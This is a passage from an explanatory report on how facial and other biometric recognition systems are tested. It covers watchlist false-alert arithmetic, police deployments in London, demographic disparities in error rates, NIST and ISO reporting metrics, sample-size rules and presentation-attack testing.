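In the examples above, *f* stayed fixed while the crowd changed, but *f* grows with the watchlist because the software compares each passer-by with everyone on it. The formula from Grother's casino example gives *f* = 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N* for a list of *N* photographs. When *N* × FMR is small, *f* is roughly equal to it, so doubling the list roughly doubles the false alerts.

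In Mansfield's results, the expected rate of false alerts at a threshold of 0.6 was one in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000 photographs and one in 60,000 for a watchlist of 1,000. The list that was ten times as long had ten times the rate, as the formula predicts.

This agreement does not test the formula, though, because Mansfield used it to get both numbers. The laboratory ran street video of volunteers against a list of 178,000 photographs of other people. Of about 4,000 passes by volunteers, 12 produced a false match, a rate of 0.3%. Mansfield then divided that rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a list of 10,000, and by 178 for a list of 1,000. To test the formula, the laboratory would need to run the same video against lists of different lengths and count the false matches each time.

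The measured 0.3% implies a false match rate of about one in 59 million per comparison. With 59 million photographs on the list, *N* × FMR would be 1, an average of one false match per stranger. By the full formula, 63% of strangers would set off an alert, because some would match two or three wrong photographs and others none.

The assumption that every comparison is equally risky is also doubtful. Seven of the 405 volunteers accounted for all 12 false matches. In a separate test with still photographs, one volunteer scored above 0.6 against five different strangers, and Mansfield could not find out why. The average rate greatly understates the risk of a false match for somebody like that.

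The raw counts from the London trials cannot settle the matter either. Fussey and Murray found no clear relation between the length of the watchlist and the number of alerts, which ranged from one with a list of 306 to 16 with a list of 1,996. Crowd size and hours of operation also varied, and the counts include both correct and false alerts.

Even a tiny false match rate can produce false alerts when a system makes enough comparisons. On 12 February 2026, the Metropolitan Police's cameras at Oxford Circus scanned about 41,000 faces in under five hours against a watchlist of 17,282 entries, which makes roughly 700 million comparisons. At Mansfield's rate for a threshold of 0.6, we would expect about 12 false alerts. The log records none, but the force had set the threshold at 0.64, where Mansfield found no false matches. The same multiplication applies wherever a rare error has many chances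 to occur, including when someone repeatedly tries to get a forbidden answer from an AI model.

### Whose question each figure answers

Dividing false alerts by faces scanned gives the chance that someone walking past a camera will be picked out by mistake. Strictly, the denominator should leave out people who are on the watchlist, but there are so few of them that the result hardly changes. This is the chance for a single pass, so a commuter who walks by every day runs the risk each time.

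The rate per face doesn't help an officer or the person the officer has just stopped, because an alert has already occurred. They need to know how often alerts are wrong.

| | Metropolitan Police trials, 2018–2019 | Metropolitan Police, 2024–2025 | British Transport Police pilot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts as a share of faces scanned | about 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| False alerts as a share of all alerts | 33% to 81% | 0.48% | 100% (one alert) |

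If human review works, the share of stops that are wrong should be lower than the share of alerts that are wrong. In the trials it was still 64%. Review can also fail after the stop. Garbett describes how officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes outside London Bridge station in February 2024 after a false match. They let him go when he showed them a photograph of his passport.

A police force planning a deployment needs to know the expected number of false alerts more than the rate. The London crowds in Mansfield's study ranged from 24,000 to 38,000 people a day, so one false alert per 6,000 people would mean four to six a day. Madeleine Stone of Big Brother Watch made this point in Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on 'improved' facial recognition*, where she said the rate was "nothing to boast about" in large cities. Her objection was fair to the figure as published, but the force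 has done much better in practice, with 12 false alerts in 231 deployments in 2025, or about one for every 19 deployments.

A police force also needs to know how many wanted people the system missed, and neither share measures this. A missed person produces no alert and is counted only as one of the millions of faces scanned. A system that missed nine out of ten wanted people could have the same 0.0003% figure as one that missed none, and its share of wrong alerts might still look acceptable.

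Measuring misses requires knowing who is in the crowd. Mansfield's volunteers wore barcoded badges, which staff scanned each time a wearer walked past the cameras, so the laboratory could count how often the software failed to recognise them. With the same face detection settings, the software found 85% of them at a threshold of 0.6 and 79% at 0.64, the setting the force now typically uses. The higher threshold eliminated the false matches in the test, but the software then missed about one listed person in five.

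If the 79% applied on the street, the 2,067 correct alerts of 2024 to 2025 would imply about 550 occasions when somebody on the watchlist passed the cameras without setting off an alert. The true number could be smaller, because the laboratory used compressed video, which may have made faces harder to recognise. It could also be larger, because the volunteers were told to walk through the cameras' field of view and not to look down at their phones.

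## How much does the result depend on who is tested?

At a threshold of 0.80, the software behind the Police National Database had an overall false positive rate of 2.7%, but few groups of volunteers had a rate close to that. According to the National Physical Laboratory, the rate was 0.04% for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The rate for Black volunteers also averages two very different rates, 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

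When this kind of search returns a false positive, police may treat someone in the database as a possible suspect. The software's false matches are mostly between people of the same sex and ethnicity, so a search for an unknown Black woman tends to return other Black women.

| False positive rate | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
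| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| All volunteers | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 reduces the disparity if it is measured as a ratio but increases it if it is measured as a difference, so a supplier and a critic could each accurately quote the figure that suits them. At 0.75, the rate for Black women is 24 times the rate for White men, and the difference is 37 percentage points. At 0.70, the ratio falls to about nine, but the difference grows to 63 points.

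Ratios are also unreliable when one of the rates is close to zero. The 0.04% for White volunteers reflects roughly one erroneous search, so one more error would have doubled it. The evidence that the groups differ at 0.80 is much stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the difference. The laboratory estimates that the probability of such a large difference arising by chance is under one in 1,000.

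Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminates the false positives, but the software then misses some groups more often than others. At that setting it found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of White volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers, and only 83.0% of Black men. At 0.80, the rates for the three ethnic groups were within a percentage point of one another.

### Changing the mix of faces

The overall false positive rate is an average across groups, so it changes when the mix of people changes. If *w* is a group's share of the searches and *f* is its false positive rate, the overall rate is the sum of *w* × *f* over all groups. The National Physical Laboratory used this kind of reweighting to estimate its results at a threshold of 0.70 for other mixes of search photographs.

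A non-mated search had a 0.34 probability of returning somebody when the six groups were equally represented. The probability was 0.15 with the ethnic mix of the census for England and Wales, and 0.13 with the mix of people arrested between 2020 and 2022. The software, threshold and database were the same in all three cases. The rate fell because White men, who have the lowest false positive rate, make up 69% of the arrests, and Black women, who have the highest, make up 1%.

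So a tester could more than halve the headline error rate by recruiting volunteers who resemble the general population. Such a sample is reasonable for predicting how many searches will go wrong, but it gives Black women almost no weight, so it is a bad choice for finding out how the software treats them.

At a threshold of 0.80, the same reweighting to the arrest mix lowers the average from 2.7% to about 0.6%. The earlier estimate that 340 police searches a month would return wrong candidates at that threshold used the 2.7% average. With the arrest mix, the estimate falls to about 70. The arrest mix may also be wrong, since many of the people in non-mated searches may never have been arrested.

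Reweighting lowers the total but doesn't make the errors more equal across groups. In the arrest mix, Asian men account for 7% of the searches but 27% of the wrong top candidates at 0.70, while White men account for 69% of the searches and 29% of those candidates. The laboratory concludes that the mix of search photographs can affect fairness more than the algorithm's own bias does. This is true of the number of people from each group who appear on candidate lists, but a search with a Black woman's photograph is still far more likely to return a stranger than a search with a White man's.

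The mix of people in the database also matters, because the software can only confuse a face with others in the database. The laboratory's database held about 30,000 photographs from each of the six groups, unlike any police database. In the 2023 test of NEC's software, Mansfield estimated the false positive rates for two more realistic watchlists, each with the ethnic mix of local arrests. At a threshold of 0.56, the rate with a London list of 10,000 was one in 920 for Black women and one in 5,800 for White men. With a South Wales list of 1,000, White men had the highest rate of any group, one in 32,000, while the rate for Black women was below one in 100,000.

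The shorter list lowers every group's rate, but only the change in who is on it can reverse the order of the groups. These estimates rest on very few false matches, particularly among White volunteers, so the exact rates are uncertain. But they show that the group this software misidentifies most may differ between Cardiff and London.

### A threshold set on one population

Suppose an owner wants a false positive rate of 2.7% from the police database software. For the laboratory's volunteers as a whole, the threshold would need to be 0.80. It would be just under 0.75 if everybody searched for were White, and about 0.83 if they were all Black women. The last two figures are interpolated from the laboratory's results. An owner who copies a threshold from somebody else's test also assumes that the people searched for will be similar to the people tested.

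NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects found that false positive rates varied between groups by factors of ten to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by less than a factor of three. According to Privacy SOS, a website of the ACLU of Massachusetts, NIST chose a threshold for each algorithm that gave a fixed false match rate for White men, such as one in 10,000, then measured the other groups at that threshold. A factor of 100 would raise that rate to one in 100 for another group.

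Many algorithms had higher false match rates for East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, but some algorithms developed in China showed the opposite pattern. The size of the gap varied greatly between algorithms. infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software* (2019), a reprint of NIST's announcement, notes that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

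NIST's announcement confusingly explained a demographic difference as a variation in an algorithm's ability to match two images of the same person. That explanation covers misses, but the larger differences were in false matches.

The problem persists in more recent results. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, which summarises NIST's results as of April 2023, reports that false positive rates in one-to-one comparison were often more than 100 times higher for the worst-served group than for the best-served one. It also says that many algorithms were 98–99% accurate for every group. Both can be true because "accurate" here refers only to finding true matches. The Center adds that the absolute differences were often below one percentage point, which is reassuring for a single comparison, but a search of a large database makes millions of comparisons.

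NIST still publishes these differences. In *FRTE Demographics*, a table last updated in March 2025 shows how each algorithm's false match rate varies by age, sex and region of birth when its threshold is set to give an overall rate of three in 100,000. The test compares people only with others of the same sex, age group and region. This is harder than comparing random pairs, many of whom differ so obviously that no software would confuse them.

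NIST attributes false matches mainly to the anatomical similarity of faces and says they occur even in pristine images. If so, better cameras won't equalise false match rates across groups, although they may well reduce misses.

### From the laboratory to the street

The National Physical Laboratory's evaluations of software from four companies (NEC, Cognitec, Idemia and Corsight) all used volunteers from a group of about 400 it had recruited in 2022. The volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. They were aged 12 to 76 and included enough Asian, Black and White people of both sexes to compare the groups. The 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity were too few to analyse separately.

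The photographs were good partly because the photographer generally retook any that were blurred or showed someone with their eyes shut. Mansfield defends this because a fair comparison between groups needs photographs of similar quality, but acknowledges that results might be worse with poorer images. The volunteers' reference photographs were also at most a day or two old, so the test couldn't measure the effect of ageing. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would match a poor security camera frame to a ten-year-old custody photograph. Mansfield suggested repeating the test with photographs degraded in a controlled way, but the 2025 evaluations of Cognitec and Idemia used the same good photographs.

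The NEC test directly measured the gap between still photographs and the street, because the same volunteers took part in both. The correct match scored below 0.66 in only five of the 1,143 photographs taken of them on a police-style smartphone. When they walked past street cameras, the software missed them 11% of the time, even at the easier threshold of 0.60 and with settings that helped it detect more faces. That is at least 25 times the miss rate for the phone photographs. Some of the difference may come from the video compression mentioned earlier.

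Crowding also affected shorter people more than taller ones. On the busiest day in Oxford Street, the software found 91% of volunteers taller than 170 cm but only 77% of the shorter ones. Mansfield attributes the gap to taller people hiding shorter ones from the camera. A test on portrait photographs would not have found this bias.

The street results also varied from day to day. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found true positive rates from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. This range was slightly wider than the range across ethnic and gender groups. Differences between days are hard to separate completely from differences between groups, because more Black volunteers attended on the Piccadilly day.

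American tests show a similar drop when the images get worse. In the NIST results that the Bipartisan Policy Center summarises, 45 of 105 search algorithms were more than 99% accurate when they searched 1.6 million police mugshots for a match to another mugshot. Only three were that accurate when the search image came from a webcam, and only three when the mugshots were taken at least 12 years apart and the database held three million. Software has improved since 2023, so these counts are out of date, but comparing results on easy and hard images would still be informative for any newer product.

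Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, argue that standard tests omit too many street conditions, such as rain, motion blur and partly covered faces. They also object that the National Physical Laboratory's test had too few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody under 12. The volunteers' ages roughly match those of people in police custody, which is appropriate for testing searches of custody photographs, but street cameras scan everybody who walks past, including young children.

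### Images left out of the count

A tester can also raise the score by leaving out images the software can't use. Suppose a police force runs 1,000 mated searches with frames from security cameras. The software can't extract a face from 300 of the frames, and it finds the right person in 630 of the other 700. The force fails to identify the person in 370 searches either way, but the true positive rate is 90% if the tester drops the unusable frames and 63% if the tester counts them as misses.

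The National Physical Laboratory included images the software couldn't read, and counted each as a search that returned no candidates. That is a miss if the person is in the database and a correct result if not. The rule is sensible, because an officer who gets no answer learns nothing from the search. But it means unusable images lower the false positive rate, and software that couldn't read any image would have a false positive rate of zero.

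The rule hardly affected the police database test because the photographs were good. Only one of the 3,513 mated searches failed in this way, and excluding that search would have raised the share of searches that ranked the right person first from 99.91% to 99.94%.

Another decision could have affected the result more. For 28 photographs with odd results, such as a failure to find the eyes, staff were able to mark the eyes by hand and run the search again, so the 99.91% figure describes the software with some human help. This isn't an unfair advantage, because police operators can do the same. But if all 28 had been mated searches that would otherwise have failed, the figure without that help would have been about 99.1%.

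The database can also leave out difficult images. In the NEC test, about 2,000 custody photographs failed to enrol at the default settings, some because they showed a face in profile. Mansfield did not adjust the settings to include them, and notes that poor watchlist photographs had tended to cause false alerts in earlier police deployments. A force with a less selective watchlist might therefore get more false alerts than the test suggests.

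A test of the algorithm alone can exclude most of the errors a complete system makes. In 2022, the US Department of Homeland Security tested combinations of cameras and algorithms on 575 volunteers. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, the median system identified 93% of people who walked through in pairs, and the department attributed about 97% of all errors to the cameras. If that share applied to the median system, a test of its algorithm alone would have shown an accuracy of about 99.8%.

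### What "not statistically significant" means

A statistical test gives a p-value, which is the probability that a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance if the groups were the same. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. A larger p-value means the test hasn't ruled out chance, which may be because the groups are alike or because there were too few errors to tell.

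The test of Corsight's software shows how much the number of errors affects whether a disparity is statistically significant. At a threshold of 50, 21 passes by volunteers set off false alerts, and the differences between groups were significant. At 55, there were seven false alerts, too few for the differences to be significant. But the false alert rate for Black volunteers was about three times the overall rate at both thresholds (1.71% against 0.52% at 50, and 0.54% against 0.17% at 55). White volunteers had no false alerts at either.

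The seven alerts came from only three people. The published averages imply that one Black woman set off five of them in ten walks past the cameras. No statistical method could reveal much about Black women in general from her results.

The National Physical Laboratory acknowledges that the number of false alerts is too small to reveal a difference. Yet by its criteria, the software is still equitable at 55. It is not equitable at 50 with a watchlist of 18,000, because there the difference is significant and the expected rate for Black women exceeds one in 1,000, the limit that police guidance suggests for most uses. At 55, scaling the laboratory's figure to the same watchlist gives an expected rate for Black women of about one in 1,200, which is only just within the limit and has a standard error as large as the estimate.

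There is a practical case for the verdict, since a higher threshold means fewer false alerts for every group. But a rule that treats a non-significant difference as equitable makes it easier to pass with a smaller test. With ten volunteers, almost any software would pass. (The next section covers how large a test needs to be.)

In the NEC results, none of the seven people who set off false alerts at a threshold of 0.60 were White, although White volunteers made 45% of the passes. If ethnicity made no difference, this would happen about 2% of the time. All seven were also aged 21 to 30. If age made no difference, all seven would fall into the same one of the four age groups only about one time in 4,000. Mansfield nevertheless reports no statistically significant imbalance at 0.60 and considers the false positive rate equitable by gender, ethnicity and age.

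These two calculations are somewhat weaker evidence because they test patterns that were already visible in the results. Still, a test designed for very small counts might have given a different result, at least for age. At a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 people who set off false alerts were Black, and Mansfield did find a significant difference between ethnic groups.

The caution in such findings tends to disappear when others repeat them. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, told readers in a 2026 briefing that the 2023 analysis found "no difference in performance between different population groups". Mansfield had found no *significant* difference by ethnicity or gender at one threshold. The briefing is wrong even if one ignores that distinction, because Mansfield did report a significant difference by age: the software found 84% of volunteers under 21 and 93% of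 those over 42. (Part of that gap was probably due to the crowd on the day the cadets came.)

The evidence of equal treatment is stronger for Idemia's software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that no stranger scored above 3,051 and no correct match scored below 3,981. Any threshold between those scores gave no errors for anyone in the test, so error rates did not differ between groups. Worse photographs or a larger database could close the gap, but this is still much stronger evidence than a non-significant difference between error rates.

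At a threshold of 2,010, well below the gap, the same software had false positive rates of 6.6% for Black volunteers and 3.5% for White volunteers. The p-value was 0.088, so the laboratory didn't count the difference as significant. Black volunteers had higher false positive rates than White volunteers in all four companies' tests whenever there were more than a few errors. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each test had used different volunteers, because a few people whose faces resemble many others could have affected all four results.

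The Metropolitan Police's cameras falsely flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, eight of whom were Black. BBC News quotes the force as saying that this was "based on a very small sample size" and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant". Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called the figure disturbing. The force's announcement did not mention that eight of the ten were Black, and said that independent testing showed the tool "performs consistently across different demographic groups".

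Eight out of ten can be statistically significant even in such a small sample, depending on what share of the people scanned were Black. Neither the force's announcement nor the BBC's article gives that share. If it was 30% and the software treated everyone alike, eight or more of the ten would be Black only about one time in 630. With a share of 40%, it would happen about one time in 80, and with 50%, one time in 18. By the usual standard, the imbalance is significant unless nearly half or more of the people scanned were Black.

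The share of Black people among those scanned was probably higher than in London as a whole, since the Greater London Authority reported that over half of the deployments in 2024 were in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents. But it would have had to be much higher for eight out of ten false matches to be unsurprising. The watchlist could also have contributed. If it included many Black people, Black passers-by would have had more chances of a false match, even if the software was equally accurate for every group.

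The force could settle part of this with little effort. Mansfield's staff estimated the size of the crowds in the 2022 tests by counting the people in one minute of every half-hour of video. Counting people by apparent ethnicity in the same way would give a rough denominator for the eight.

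## What do biometric evaluators report instead of one number?

Biometric evaluators fix one error rate, measure another, and report both. NIST's leaderboard for one-to-one face comparison sets each algorithm to a stated false match rate, usually one in a million, and lists the share of true matches it then misses. Readers can see from the false match rate how strict the setting was. In March 2026 an algorithm from the company Iris ID placed 112th in one category with a miss rate of 1.08%, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

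### One error rate at a fixed value of the other

For database searches, evaluators fix the false positive identification rate (FPIR). They run many non-mated searches and keep the highest score from each. Grother and colleagues had about 331,000 such searches, so an FPIR of 0.001 puts the threshold at roughly the 331st highest of those scores. Evaluators then run the mated searches and count how many fail to return the right person at or above that threshold. Each algorithm gets whatever threshold produces the same false positive rate, so it doesn't matter whether a developer scores faces from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 19,000.

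NIST reports miss rates instead of hit rates partly because, as Grother and colleagues say, readers become inured to numbers in the high nineties. If the hit rate of an entry gate falls from 98.5% to 97%, twice as many legitimate users get stuck, but the two percentages look almost alike. The doubling is easier to notice when it is written as a rise in the miss rate from 1.5% to 3%.

The choice of fixed rate can matter a lot. A report card that NIST updated in May 2026 gives these results for one iris recognition algorithm searching a database of 500,000 people.

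| | Misses at an FPIR of 0.01 | Misses at an FPIR of 0.001 | Right person not ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both eyes | 0.51% | 0.61% | 0.37% |
| One eye | 1.2% | 11.3% | 0.83% |

Tightening the threshold to cut false positives tenfold adds almost no misses when the system has images of both eyes, but makes misses about nine times as common when it has only one. Someone who saw only the first column would think the one-eye system slightly worse and would not expect such a large increase. A single operating point is therefore incomplete, and NIST publishes the full trade-off curve beside it.

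NIST's *IREX 10*, the guide to the metrics in its iris recognition tests, has dropped the equal error rate, which measures error at a threshold that system owners rarely use.

### Investigation and identification

NIST also keeps separate tables for two uses of search, which it calls investigation and identification. In investigation, the threshold is zero, the software returns a ranked list of fixed length, and a person always reviews it. In identification, the threshold is high, most non-mated searches return nobody, and a person looks only when something goes wrong or an alarm sounds. For investigation, NIST reports how often the right person is not ranked first, or not in the top 50. FPIR would be uninformative here because it is always 100%.

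The same software can have very different miss rates in the two uses. In the 2021 results of Grother and colleagues, the best algorithms searched mugshots of 12 million people with miss rates approaching 0.1% when they only had to rank the right person first. When the evaluators allowed only one non-mated search in 1,000 to return anybody, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5%, and every other algorithm in the comparison missed more than 8%. Newer software does better, but the cause of the gap remains. Old or poor photographs of the right person score low, while twins and lookalikes score high, so a threshold strict enough to exclude the lookalikes also excludes some of the right people.

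The right threshold often depends on how many people are available to check the results. Grother and colleagues give the example of a passport office that receives 10,000 applications a day and looks for applicants who already hold a passport under another name. If its staff can review ten cases an hour, the office might choose an FPIR of 0.024. That would produce 240 false alarms a day if nearly all applicants were honest, so staff would have to work around the clock to review them all. An office with one eight-hour shift could review only 80 a day, so it would need an FPIR of 0.008 and would have to accept more misses.

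Investigation also takes labour, which its miss rates don't measure. Suppose a reviewer checks up to 50 candidates per search and stops on finding the right one. Even if the algorithm always ranks the right person first, the reviewer checks one face in a mated search and all 50 in a non-mated one. If half the searches are non-mated, that averages 25.5 faces per search. A better algorithm can't reduce this average, but a threshold can, by removing low-scoring candidates before the reviewer sees them.

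Grother and colleagues recommend including non-mated searches even in a test that reports only how often the right person ranks first. Otherwise, a developer who knows that every search has a correct answer can exploit that, for instance by building software that always returns its best guess with confidence.

### How the ranking changes with the task

Software that ranks near the top on one kind of photograph may rank lower on another. In the March 2026 results, a new algorithm from the American company ROC had the fourth-lowest miss rate for comparing mugshots and the fifth-lowest for photographs taken at border crossings. It ranked 14th when one of the two photographs showed the face turned well to the side.

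The developer Neurotechnology gives a fuller comparison on its own page, *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, which lists NIST's results for six tasks as of October 2026. For each task, the page gives the company's miss rate, the lowest rate among its competitors, and the median for all developers with a result.

| Photographs compared | False match rate fixed at | Neurotechnology | Best competitor | Median developer |
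|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.22% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.23% | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with a difference in angle of 45° or more | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.96% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.35% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and unattended kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.78% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

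Neurotechnology's miss rate on mugshots is a tenth higher than the best competitor's, a gap few buyers would care about, but on faces at an angle it is four times the best competitor's. The median developer is also close to the leader on mugshots but far behind on most of the harder tasks, so a buyer who wants software for a border gate would learn little from the mugshot ranking.

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the false match rate is ten times stricter in three of them. The kiosk figures would be at least as bad at the stricter setting, and probably worse. Most kiosk errors occur because people look down at the screen while the camera above it takes their picture.

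Places near the top also mean less when the scores are close together. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, reported in August that the gaps between developers in face searches were narrowing. NIST's iris tables give a 90% confidence interval for each miss rate, and for the two-eye result above it is 0.51% plus or minus 0.07 points. A rival at 0.55% would rank lower without being demonstrably worse. (Because all the algorithms search for the same images, a direct comparison of their errors could detect a smaller difference than these intervals suggest.)

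A product's rank can change with the measure used, but it doesn't always. In February 2026 the iris company Omnigarde came sixth of 32 developers for ranking the right person first and eighth on the error trade-off, according to OC Startup Council's *OC’s Omnigarde Announces Breakthrough in Iris Recognition Benchmark*. Biometric Update's *Neurotechnology takes top spot in NIST iris recognition evaluation* relays Neurotechnology's statement that it came first on both measures, with one eye and with two.

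### Three kinds of test

All these rankings come from tests on stored images. The international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795-1, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), distinguishes this kind of test from two others and requires a report to make clear which kind it describes.

A *technology evaluation* runs algorithms on a fixed collection of images. Evaluators can repeat exactly the same test on every new product and make billions of comparisons, but they don't test how a system captures images of live people. A *scenario evaluation* tests a complete system with volunteers in a mock-up of its intended use. An *operational evaluation* measures one installed system with its real users in its real surroundings.

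A technology evaluation measures an algorithm's basic ability to tell people apart, while a scenario evaluation also includes how people interact with the system, according to the abstract of the standard's second part in Genorma's standards catalogue. The American test in which cameras caused nearly all the errors was a scenario evaluation. iTeh Standards lists monitoring access-control kiosks and judging pilot schemes among the uses of operational evaluation. The main difficulty with operational evaluation is that the evaluator often doesn't know the right answers, such as how many wanted people London's cameras missed. The National Physical Laboratory's test with badged volunteers in real crowds falls somewhere between a scenario and an operational evaluation.

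### Failed captures and second tries

A biometric system can fail before it compares anything. Under ISO/IEC 19795-1, evaluators report a failure-to-enrol rate, the share of people the system can't register, and a failure-to-acquire rate, the share of attempts that yield no usable image. People who can't register aren't counted in the later error rates. If a fingerprint system fails to enrol 2% of a company's staff and wrongly rejects 1% of the rest, it fails 2.98% of the staff, although its reported rejection rate could be 1%.

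When the software can't read a search image, Grother and colleagues follow the same rule as the National Physical Laboratory and count the search as returning nobody. This makes sense at a gate, where people want the system to recognise them, but it can be dangerous where they don't. A man applying for a visa under a second name would be glad to submit a photograph that the software can't read, and the rule would credit the system for returning nobody. Grother and colleagues say that in such uses staff should investigate an unreadable image as if it had set off an alarm.

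Retries complicate the figures. The false match rate and the false non-match rate describe single comparisons. ISO/IEC 19795-1 reserves the terms false accept rate and false reject rate for a whole *transaction*, which includes all the attempts that the system allows. Suppose a phone wrongly rejects its owner on 5% of attempts and allows three. If the failures are pure chance, all three attempts fail in about one in 8,000 transactions. If instead the phone never recognises one owner in 20 and always recognises the rest, 5% of attempts still fail, but so do 5% of transactions. Real systems are somewhere in between, and evaluators can find out where only by letting people retry during the test.

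A stranger gets the same extra tries, so with a false match rate of one in 10,000 per attempt, the chance that a stranger gets in within three attempts can be as high as three in 10,000. It may be lower, because somebody who doesn't resemble the owner on the first attempt probably won't on the third. A supplier could make both error rates look lower by quoting false rejections per transaction and false acceptances per attempt.

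### How many trials, and how many errors

A test with no errors limits how high the true error rate could be, but doesn't show that it is zero. If each trial has probability *p* of an error and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. This is the rule of three: after *n* trials without an error, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without an error, the rate could still be 1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an error, and a claim of below one in a million takes about three million.

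Biometric Update's *ROC tops NIST fingerprint identification benchmark* reports that Dermalog's software had no misses in one category at an FPIR of 0.001 or lower. That is an excellent result, but its strength depends on the number of mated searches. If there were 3,000, the true miss rate could be as high as one in 1,000.

When errors do occur, the precision of the measured error rate depends more on the number of errors than on the number of trials. According to the rule of 30, which NIST researchers introduced for tests of speaker recognition, a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. A count of *k* rare errors has a standard deviation of about √*k*, which is 18% of the count when *k* is 30. A 90% interval extends about 1.6 times that far on each side, or about 30%. With ten errors, the margin is about 50%, and reducing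 it to 10% takes around 270 errors.

By this rule, few of the false positive rates from the British street tests are precise. Mansfield's NEC result is based on 12 false matches, and the Corsight result at a threshold of 55 on seven. NIST ran far more searches. In the mugshot test by Grother and colleagues, an FPIR of 0.001 corresponds to about 331 errors, and they put the true rate below 0.00115 with 99% confidence.

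Both rules assume independent trials, which biometric tests rarely have. Comparing 245 volunteers with one another gives 29,890 pairs, almost exactly the number needed under the rule of three for a false match rate of one in 10,000. But each volunteer appears in 244 of those pairs. One person whose face resembles many others could cause several false matches, as one of Mansfield's volunteers did, and a different group of 245 might include three such people or none. ISO/IEC 19795-1 therefore favours more people over more attempts by the same people.

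A larger test also can't correct mislabelled data. Grother and colleagues looked at 600 mated mugshot searches in which at least one of two leading algorithms had failed. In about 15%, the photographs had been mislabelled and clearly showed two different people. In about 30%, one of the images was of a tattoo that contained a face. No algorithm could have got these right, so the measured miss rate could not fall below about 0.18%. One Microsoft algorithm reached that limit, which suggests that its remaining misses came from errors in the data rather than the software. False positives were even harder to check, because reviewers could seldom tell whether a pair of photographs showed twins, unrelated lookalikes, or one person with two records.

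### Fake faces and fingers

The false match rates so far are for strangers who make no effort to look like somebody else. Another standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers presentation attacks, in which someone holds up a photograph of the phone's owner or presses a silicone finger on the sensor. The standard has testers group the fakes by type, such as printed photographs, videos on a tablet, or masks of a given material.

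The tester presents each type of fake many times and reports, for each type, the share that the detector takes for a live person. The headline figure for each level of attacker effort is the highest of these rates. An average would be misleading because attackers choose their method. Suppose a face system accepts none of 300 printed photographs, 3 of 300 videos and 90 of 300 masks. The average is about 10%, but an attacker with a mask gets through 30% of the time. Adding three more types of fake that never worked would lower the average to about 5% without changing the attacker's chances.

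The standard pairs this figure with the share of real people whom the detector mistakes for fakes. A detector that rejected everybody would score perfectly on the first figure alone.

The rule of three is weaker here. If 150 presentations of a mask all fail, its success rate is probably below 2%. A better mask made the following month could succeed much more often, and a test can't put an upper limit on the success rate of a type of fake that nobody tried.

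### From a measurement to a pass mark

ISO/IEC 19795-1 and ISO/IEC 30107-3 tell testers how to measure and report errors, but not how many errors are too many. NIST sets limits in SP 800-63-4, the 2025 edition of its digital identity guidelines, which US federal agencies use for their online services. A biometric login must have a false match rate of one in 10,000 or lower; the previous edition accepted one in 1,000. The guidelines recommend, but don't require, that the software miss fewer than 5% of true matches. As with unlocking a phone, a false match is the more serious error here.

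The false match limit covers only a single comparison by an ordinary stranger, so the guidelines add other protections. They allow a face or fingerprint only together with a physical device such as a phone, and they allow only five failed tries in a row before a delay, or ten if the system can detect fakes. Five tries at one in 10,000 each give a stranger who has stolen the phone at most a one in 2,000 chance of being falsely matched.

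The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes logging in without passwords, certifies biometric components against similar limits. Its programme opened in 2018 with a false accept limit of one in 10,000 and a test of at least 245 people, the number the rule of three suggests. A product passes only if the upper end of an 80% confidence interval for its false accept rate is below the limit, so a supplier can't benefit from a small test. FIDO also limits how often a product may accept each type of fake. This limit was 20% at first, and FIDO has since lowered it to as little as 7%. Even 7% is 700 times the limit for ordinary strangers, which gives some idea of how much harder it is to keep out a prepared attacker.

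### Who chooses the fixed rate, and whether rankings hold in the field

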